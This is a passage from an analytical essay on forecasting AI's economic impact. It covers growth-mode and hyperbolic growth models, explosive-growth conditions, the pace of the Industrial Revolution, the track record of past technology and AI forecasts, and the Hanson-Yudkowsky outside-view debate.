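| Unnamed | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The second fit gives industry an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. In this fit, the economy has not reached that speed because the shift to industry is unfinished and passed its midpoint only in 2020. Dividing 6.3 years by the two earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson also counts a jump from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, to the growth of foraging populations. Dividing by that speed-up gives 2.1 weeks.

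The one-to-two-week forecast thus assumes an economy on its way to growth of nearly 12% a year. At the midpoint of a transition the old and new modes count equally, so the second fit implies growth of about 5.5% in 2020. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. This is a reason to start from a doubling time of 15 years and accept the longer forecast doubling times that result. Hanson's later IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from 15 years and cites speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. It still forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month, although its own figures give three weeks to three months.

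### What two jumps can support

Hanson assumes that the next jump will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Even if it does, we can learn little about that distribution from two examples. Among any three jumps drawn from it, each is equally likely to be the middle-sized one. The third therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling between the first two, as a forecast of "three weeks to three months" requires.

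The number of jumps is also debatable. A historian could reasonably count the 58-year curve as a real mode, since it dominates from 1730 to 1903, roughly the age of steam. The speed-ups since farming would then be about 15 times and 4 times, and a next jump of either size would bring the doubling time to one year or four years, respectively. Hanson lists both results. An economy that doubles every four years grows at 19% a year, which is remarkable, but people in this debate usually reserve "explosive growth" for a world economy growing more than 30% a year.

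The forager doubling time is based on very little data. Growth from 10,000 people two million years ago to 4 million at the start of farming amounts to 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. Hanson had only one population estimate between those dates. The figures fit steady growth, but they would also fit long periods of no growth interrupted by bursts. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on these early eras "pretty poor".

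When Hanson fitted the first model only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. This result is impressive, but it tests whether the model can extend a growth mode that had already begun, and a forecast about AI needs a model that can predict a new one. The equivalent test would be to predict the Industrial Revolution using only data up to 1700, which include just one earlier jump in world output.

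Forecasts of when the next jump will come are weaker still. Two jumps in about 10,000 years is a rate of 2% a century. But Hanson measures each era in doublings of output. Foraging lasted about nine doublings, farming seven and industry ten by 2008, so by that measure the next jump looks overdue. Both base rates come from the same history, and choosing between them depends on whether new growth modes depend on the passage of time or on the size of the economy, which two cases are too few to settle. Hanson's first fit gives possible dates from 1963 to 2162. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that self-improving AI has too little in common with farming or industry for any of these figures to apply.

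Hanson's conclusion assumes the pattern will continue, and he accepts that the economy may instead be near its limits. The evidence does support the weaker claim that growth rates have changed by large factors before. A century or two of steady growth is therefore poor evidence that they can't change again.

### Growth that speeds up continuously

Other economists explain the same history without jumps. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer argued that larger populations produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output feeds a larger population. Ideas have this effect because any number of people can use one at once. A country that doubles its workers and factories can roughly double its output with the ideas it already has, and if it also doubles its stock of useful ideas, output quadruples. In Roodman's account of such an economy, having four times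 the output to reinvest triples each input in the next generation, and output rises ninefold.

Kremer tested the theory on five regions that were cut off from one another after the last ice age. The larger a region's initial population, the more advanced its technology was by 1500, as the theory predicts. Chance alone would produce this exact ranking once in 120 times. But Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that Eurasia also seems to have begun with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did, which may explain part of the ranking.

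The simplest equation for growth of this kind is

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

where Y is output, a is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time output quadruples. Mathematicians call the path that results from a positive B hyperbolic.

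Solving the equation from a starting output of Y₀ gives

Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − aBt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, Y is infinite. This happens at t = 1/(B × aY₀^B), and since aY₀^B is the current growth rate, the time left is

1/(B × current growth rate)

With growth of 3% a year and B = 0.5, the result is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and each later one takes 29% less time than the one before, so the next three take 13.8, 9.8 and 6.9 years. There are infinitely many doublings, but their lengths add up to only 67 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1.

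The equation can't hold all the way to that date. One day before it, the economy would have to double in seven hours, which is less time than people need to plan a factory. The equation assumes that people turn output into new machines, workers and ideas without delay. This assumption causes little error while the economy takes 20 years to double, but it becomes absurd long before then. The date also depends heavily on the inputs. If current growth were 2% instead of 3%, the date would be 100 years away.

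A calculation from 1960 shows the danger of taking literally the date when a growth curve becomes infinite. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day was evidently a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. By then, population growth had fallen to about half of its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes the return of hyperbolic growth as a hypothesis about software that improves itself, and notes that its proponents treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down.

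The equation's prediction for the years before the breakdown is more serious. In the example, growth passes 30% a year 6.7 years before the breakdown, when output is 100 times its starting level. Whether the economy could follow the curve that far depends on how well the curve describes history and whether its causes still operate.

### Fitting the curve to history

David Roodman made the most careful attempt to fit such a curve while at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) added random shocks to the equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention could change all later history. The data ran from 10,000 BCE, when output was about $1.6 billion a year (4 million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The best estimate of B was 0.55. Roodman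 had hoped the shocks would make an explosion merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain, with a median date of 2047.

Actual output mostly stays close to the middle of the model's range, but the exceptions form a pattern. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it has been surprisingly low since 1990. Given only the data up to 1700, the model put the output actually reached in 1820 at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. Leaving random shocks aside, the formula for the time left implies that output would have had to grow about 6.5% in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later with B = 0.55. That is nearly twice the 3.7% average of the preceding two decades.

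The model also does badly on related data. When Roodman fitted it to output per person, the median path exploded by 6600 BCE. When he fitted it to total output using rival estimates of early output, with data ending in 2000, the median explosion date was 2022.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable. In one simulation, adding natural resources that growth uses up turned the explosion into a collapse. On this reading, the model counts against the assumption that growth must settle at a steady rate. It doesn't show that AI-driven abundance is more likely than disaster, or when either would happen.

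The early figures are a serious weakness. One database that Roodman drew on puts the error in its population estimates at 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. A widely used set of such estimates came with the assurance that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman raised all the figures by their margins of error, then lowered them all, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This addresses the worry that the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but it doesn't show whether growth rose smoothly between them or in steps, because each test moves every figure in the same direction.

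Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that history gives less reason to expect an explosion than people might suppose. He found it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change of phase. In reply, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

The choice between steps and a smooth curve doesn't settle what to expect from AI, because growth could speed up again either way. A new technology could set off another jump in Hanson's account, and a larger supply of ideas could restart the acceleration in Kremer's. Someone who expects neither has to explain why growth rose in the past but won't rise again.

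### Steady growth and falling fertility

Output per person in the United States, which is usually taken to represent the world's richest economies, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, compared this steady trend with the acceleration in world growth over the previous 10,000 years. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second took about 500, so a naive extrapolation predicts 30% growth within a few decades. Davidson gives the steady trend more weight for the near future because it is more recent and much better measured, and gives the long acceleration more weight the further ahead the forecast goes.

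Falling fertility can explain how both trends arose. Until the late nineteenth century, richer societies had more surviving children, and more people produced more ideas. From about 1880, parents in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. More output then made people richer but no longer led to more people, which broke one link in Kremer's loop. Growth stopped accelerating at about the time this theory predicts.

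A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* finds this unsurprising, since models of early growth usually stop fitting at some point. That is a fair criticism of extending Roodman's curve to 2047. But if falling fertility ended the acceleration, the steady growth since then is weak evidence about a world where something other than children can supply the missing workers and researchers.

Davidson also questions whether steady growth is a natural state. In most theories of technological progress, growth is constant only if some quantity has an exact value. Growth explodes if the quantity is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower. Davidson is about 75% confident in one explanation for steady growth, which is that ideas have been getting harder to find while the number of researchers has risen fast enough to compensate. That compensation should weaken as population growth slows.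 On this theory, the default prediction for a century without advanced AI is that growth slows, so a forecaster who expects 2% a year until 2100 also needs an argument.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) give a different reason to expect a slowdown. They find strong evidence, across countries and periods, that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If a productivity index of 100 gains one point a year, it grows by 1% at first but by only 0.5% once it reaches 200. This pattern does not support the idea that a larger economy automatically grows faster. But like the other long-run trends, it comes from economies in which people did nearly all the research.

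### What AI would have to do

AI would restore the loop if it could do the work that people now do, in research as well as in production. More output would then pay for more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output. Growing a human workforce takes decades, while a company can copy a program as soon as it has the computers to run it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* states that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines could substitute for human labor.

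Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express the condition as

λ/φ + β > 1

The ratio λ/φ measures how far additional research raises productivity, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The value taken from US data is 0.32, so doubling research spending eventually raises productivity by about 25% (2^0.32). The other term, β, measures how much output rises when all the inputs that money can buy more of increase. Growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1.

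Today, output can buy more machines but not many more people. Machines have a β of about 0.3, so the sum is about 0.62 and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do all human work, β would be close to 1 and the sum would be close to 1.32. The sum reaches the threshold of 1 when β is 0.68. In this simplified arithmetic, AI would cross that threshold by taking over a little more than half of all work, measured by its share of income.

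That is probably too easy, because it assumes that plentiful machine work can largely make up for scarce human work. Suppose instead that every product needs fixed amounts of ten equally time-consuming tasks and that AI does nine of them at no cost. People can all move to the tenth task and produce ten times as much. After this one-off gain, further growth depends on people doing the tenth task faster. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect. The case for explosive growth therefore needs AI that can do virtually everything, or an economy that can manage with very little of what AI can't do.

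A separate calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain, and so enough to do one worker's job, costs about $15,000. If software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and an economy reinvested 20% of its output, the stock of AI workers would grow fast enough to push economic growth above 30% a year. Western countries have saved at such rates before. The brain's computing power and the software's efficiency are both uncertain, and a large error in either would change the result.

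After reviewing nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Davidson is more cautious. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives a probability of at least 10% for this century, while Erdil and Besiroglu report Davidson's figure as 30%, which is conditional on sufficiently advanced AI being developed. The two figures are consistent if such AI has about a one-in-three chance of arriving. That is between Davidson's estimate for human-level AI by 2100, about 20%, and a colleague's 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement between growth forecasts is about whether and when the AI will arrive.

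Later work has mostly refined the conditions. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes the gap that remains between the two views. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, while growth of 30% a year would multiply world output almost 14-fold in the same time. Potlogea and Ho's research group built a model, GATE, to connect the two views, and AI-driven growth took off more easily in it than they had expected. GATE links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, so this result is reliable only if that link is accurate.

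*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers a smaller loop, in which AI does research that makes AI run more efficiently. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI research labor. Progress then accelerates only if the benefit of extra labor outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas, so the ratio corresponding to λ/φ must exceed 1. The figure for the US economy is only 0.32. A software-only loop, unlike one that also builds more computers and factories, therefore needs much better returns to research than the economy as a whole has had.

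Acceleration might also begin and then stop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because frictions in finite systems usually bend such curves into an S shape well before growth becomes infinite. Nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI research. If output first rose tenfold within a decade, the world economy would still have grown far faster than ever before, but an extra gain of about 15% over the same decade would look much like the internet boom.

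### The pace of the Industrial Revolution

People who expect AI to cause a sudden break and people who expect gradual change both cite the Industrial Revolution. It was a break when viewed over centuries, but change was slow within a working life, even in Britain, where it began.

The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated in 1992 that British output grew by about 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Population was also growing quickly, so output per person rose by only about half a percent a year from 1801 to 1831, which is slower than in almost any rich country today outside recession years.

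Wages rose more slowly still. Robert Allen, another economic historian, compared them with output per worker in *Engels' Pause* (2009):

| Britain | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

A weaver born in 1780 could have worked for half a century and seen average real wages rise by only about a tenth, while the weaver's grandchildren would have seen them more than double. Someone judging the Industrial Revolution by wages in 1830 would have concluded that little had happened, although the growth rate had already roughly tripled.

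Recent uses of the comparison draw on different parts of this record. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) focuses on the long-run gains, promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Pope Leo XIV had in mind the decades in which workers saw little of those gains. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that AI was part of "another industrial revolution" and that it posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. He took his name partly from Leo XIII, who had written about the condition of workers during the first one.

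Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the comparison to argue for continuity. The Industrial Revolution broke the old limits on growth, but it came in waves, and politics and resources constrained it throughout. Makrehchi concludes that history contains no singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually learned to govern. Hanson calls the same event a singularity, but they disagree more about the word than the facts. Hanson applies it to any sudden jump in the growth rate, while Makrehchi reserves it for changes that escape control. There is good evidence that societies eventually adapted to industry, but they had generations to do so.

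How much time they would have with AI depends on which feature of the Industrial Revolution carries over. If a transition of this kind takes a couple of centuries because institutions and habits change only as one generation replaces another, AI's effects will also be slow. Hanson instead measures the transition against how long the earlier economy took to double. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, so a transition of 225 years took a quarter of one doubling. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so a transition of the same relative length would take less than four years. Hanson himself projects that if the next transition were as gradual in these terms as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change.

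Both readings fit the one industrial revolution on record. Which one applies to AI depends on what limits the pace of change. Laws, careers and buildings still change about as slowly as they did in the nineteenth century, and as long as they delay AI's effects, calendar time is the better guide. An economy in which AI did nearly all the work, including designing and building more AI, would have fewer such delays.

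## The comparison with earlier failed predictions

Farming, steam engines and electric motors are precedents for AI as a technology. Another way to take the outside view is to compare the forecast about AI with earlier forecasts. People have predicted new ages many times, and most of those predictions came true late or never. The forecast that AI will transform the world is a prediction of the same kind, so on this view the default assumption is that it is wrong.

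### Taw's class of new worlds

In the Less Wrong post *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw argues that beliefs in a coming new world, such as the Singularity, have a success rate of 0%, and that predictions based on technology that "isn't even remotely here" have hardly ever succeeded.

Taw's conclusion is milder than the dismissal Yudkowsky describes. Taw gives these beliefs a very low probability, but invites readers to find a reference class in which they do well and asks whether the outside view reliably fails in some situations. In the comments, taw adds that a forecaster with only a few past cases should take seriously the chance of something more extreme than any of them, while one with thousands should not. Taw concedes that exact figures are hard to work out because the cases are almost never independent.

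The argument is most useful to people who can't judge the details. The commenter CronoDAS points out that anyone can produce a good-sounding argument for almost anything, and that outsiders to a field can't tell well-supported facts from lies. The record of similar claims may be the best evidence they have.

Another commenter, Roko, suggests that reference classes work when cases that look alike also share the hidden features that determine the outcome. AI forecasts and religious prophecies both predict enormous change, but the prophecies depended on supernatural intervention, while AI forecasts depend on machines that people are already building and improving. The failure of the prophecies is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is decent evidence that people like to believe a new world is coming.

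### Which predictions count

Calculating a success rate requires a list of predictions and their outcomes, which taw's post doesn't include. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed compiling such a list for predictions of unprecedented events. Another objected that a forecast doesn't take an outside view if somebody has to invent its reference class.

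Any such list would depend on what its compiler chose to include. In the 1790s the French philosopher Condorcet predicted that the same land would feed far more people, that average lives would grow much longer and that women would gain equal rights. Much of this has happened in much of the world. If his forecast counts as predicting a new world, the success rate is above zero. Taw, as quoted by another commenter, responded to examples of great change in the past by saying that "These were slow gradual changes over time". That answer keeps the rate at zero by counting only sudden changes, but the class then no longer covers a forecast that AI will transform the economy over 40 years. People also tend to stop calling a prediction a prophecy once it has come true, so a list of prophecies is biased towards failures.

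The count is misleading in two other ways. Nobody could record a successful prediction of human extinction, so such predictions would have a recorded success rate of 0% however high the risk was. Many failed predictions also repeat one another. Tens of thousands of Americans expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844 because of one preacher's calculations, so their error is closer to one failed prediction than to tens of thousands.

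Memories of successful predictions are no more reliable. Taw claimed that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union except people who predicted it every year. A commenter, MatthewB, replied that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had given the country ten years at most. Hanson asked whether any document recorded this. After asking around, MatthewB could report only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them partly after the fact.

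Taw's rule would have rejected at least one accurate and very important forecast. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of useful atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, also a physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that same year, and the first atomic bombs exploded 12 years later. In 1933 the bomb was clearly a technology that wasn't remotely here. Taw could fairly reply that a good rule will sometimes reject a true forecast, and that most imagined superweapons never worked. But Szilard had described a mechanism and said it needed an element that releases two neutrons when it absorbs one. A physicist who examined that argument could have given it better odds than the average superweapon. Similarly, physicists reject perpetual motion machines because a known law forbids them, not just because nobody has built one.

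Some forecasts correctly predicted a technology but were wrong about how it would change society. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel in which the survivors of an atomic war set up a world government. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who helped create the network that became the internet, predicted online communities of people who lived far apart but shared interests. They also wrote, perhaps not quite seriously, that unemployment would disappear forever. These forecasts count as failures if each is scored as a whole, even though the atomic bomb and the internet both arrived.

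### What AI researchers promised

A more moderate version of the argument uses only the history of AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes it as the view that excited technologists have always expected transformative AI soon, so today's estimates are probably wrong too.

Three founders of AI made optimistic predictions in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

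Open Philanthropy reviewed this history in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*. According to the summary Karnofsky quotes, hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers commonly exaggerate what the best-known predictions implied. For example, in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, the organizers wrote only that a summer's work could bring a significant advance on one or more problems. People often say they expected to solve AI in one summer.

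After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The second period of hype, in the early 1980s, was mainly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as diagnosing an infection. These programs disappointed many companies, but that is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because few experts were making them.

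On this account, AI researchers have had only one earlier wave of overconfident forecasts about human-level AI. Karnofsky concludes that the history gives little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on well-researched estimates. He was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy and discloses that it did the review itself, so a skeptic might want a second opinion on how much hype there was. The review is also less reassuring about expert judgement than about the number of waves. Its author guesses that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized the early optimists at the time, would have been persuasive even without hindsight. A careful reader in 1970 might therefore have rejected the forecasts on their merits, without a reference class.

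Both early forecasts came true, but took about four times as long as predicted. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, about 40 years after the prediction instead of ten, and a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. Somebody who took these forecasts as a guide would stretch a five-year AI forecast to 20 years, but would not reduce its eventual probability to zero. However, two predictions by the same two people are a small sample, and Simon's larger claim about all human work has still not come true.

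### Forecasts that expected too little

More recent forecasts have dates, probabilities and known outcomes, and many erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's scores on standard tests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to correctly answer 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%.

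Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023 and added his own forecasts. The best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his range, so he had expected slightly more progress than occurred. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusual accuracy) still expected too little progress.

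The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. On four measures of AI progress, the outcomes were much better than most participants expected:

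| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the probability of all four occurring would have been about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

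The same people expected too much progress in green technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. The participants therefore had no general bias toward continuity, since they overestimated change in one field and underestimated it in another.

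Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The result supports predicting continuity by default, but it offers little guidance about the cases where continuity fails.

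The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was by 2100.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, forecast the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another of the problems. *Introducing LEAP* reports a median expert forecast of 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts at 30% or less and a quarter at 81% or more. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional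 Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

AI did it much sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

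Yet the 2030 forecast has not formally failed, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require a wait of at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet, as well as general acceptance among mathematicians. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute does not consider computer verification enough and also requires mathematicians to understand the proof. Recognition could come by 2030, but the institute took seven years to recognize the Poincaré proof. A similar delay would make the answer for 2030 "no", even though AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis four years earlier.

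The wording also requires five specialists to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". That seems likely here. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he guided the work to the right setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

The requirement that the institute recognize a solution in time explains part of the low 2030 figure. A forecaster who thought AI had a 40% chance of solving a problem in time, and the institute a 50% chance of recognizing the solution in time, would have answered 20%. The requirement matters much less for 2040, because a solution could appear as late as about 2038, 13 years after the survey, and still be recognized in time. A 60% chance spread evenly over 13 years is about 7% a year (1 − 0.4^(1/13)), and forecasters who expected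 AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance. AI then solved two of the problems within about a year and a half. Events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, but this one fits the pattern of the tournament results.

Other forecasters were surprised too. In late 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Mowshowitz reports that in July, Metaculus users expected a Riemann proof in the 2040s, and that just before the proof they expected one in about 2035. Some of those predictions were out of date, as Mowshowitz notes, but even the up-to-date ones were probably years too late.

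One panel member did better by giving the base rate less weight. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noted that people had solved only one of seven problems that were on average about a century old. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland found this credible enough to give 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although a rival company solved one first. But statements by AI executives are not reliable in general, and Mayland had to decide whether to trust this one.

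### Forecasts that expected too much

Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred, though its error was much smaller. A self-assessment of its 2025 predictions, made in early 2026, put measurable progress very roughly at 65% of the predicted pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on track. At that pace, a milestone two years away in the scenario would take about three years (2/0.65). That error is modest compared with Simon and Newell's factor of four, but the scenario's most radical events still lay ahead, and a good result in the first year is only weak evidence that they will happen.

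Predictions about jobs have a longer history of failure. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists warned President Johnson that computers and automated machines were breaking the link between work and income. Unemployment was about 5% that year and had fallen to 3.5% by 1969. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI learned to read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists' employment and pay were still rising in 2026.

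It is too early to tell whether newer warnings will fail. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. A year later, American unemployment was below 5%, so the rise had not happened within one year, but four years of the forecast period remained.

Technologists have been too optimistic about growth as well. In 1997 the magazine *Wired* announced a "long boom", driven largely by computers and the internet, that could eventually double the world economy every dozen years. That would require growth of about 6% a year. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, even though the internet spread as widely as the magazine had predicted.

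### Capability and social effect

One survey allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of forecast, because the same people made both. At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people what would happen that year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

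| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
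| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were fairly accurate about capabilities, with errors in both directions. They overestimated public concern by a factor of about three and underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct one, the growth rates most of them assumed would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

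Errors about capability have therefore depended on who was forecasting and when. AI's founders expected too much progress in the 1950s and 1960s. Since 2021, superforecasters and most expert panels have expected too little, at least on tests and in mathematics, while people who follow AI closely have been about right or somewhat too optimistic. Forecasts of social effects have more often predicted too much change, especially in jobs and growth. Revenue is the main exception, perhaps because a company can buy access to a model in a day but may need years to reorganize its work around the model.

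The history of hype is therefore a better reason to doubt a forecast of mass unemployment by 2030 than to doubt a forecast that AI will solve a particular scientific problem by then. Even for capabilities, the recent record comes mostly from tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so a good score doesn't show that AI can automate that research.

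The tournament's next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, covers both kinds of forecast. It includes questions on the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and on whether Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance that he will say so at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

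## The view that AI has no usable precedent

Comparing AI to electric motors, the rise of farming or failed prophecies leads to three different forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks none of these comparisons is a good guide to AI that improves itself. He argued about this for years with Robin Hanson, who agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects but thought history could still help predict them.

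### When past cases are similar enough

The argument began on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an invention might come about and neglect how long similar inventions took. Yudkowsky replied that no past case resembled AI closely enough. He wanted data that were close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one barrel of balls. Without such data, he thought, nobody could make a meaningful numerical estimate of when AI would arrive.

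His 2010 post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, gives a more usable condition. The past cases should be "no more dissimilar to the next case than to each other", and similar forces should be at work in all of them. Suppose a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish another one 8 days early. Most people would bet that she'll finish it a day or two early, whatever reasons she gives for why this time is different, because her record reflects both her working habits and her unreliable plans.

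Hanson's growth modes are based on a few transitions, the earliest of them hundreds of millions of years apart, involving animals, foragers, farmers and factories. Yudkowsky doubts the extrapolation from them, but he objects mainly to treating it as final because of studies about homework and Christmas shopping, which tested very different kinds of predictions.

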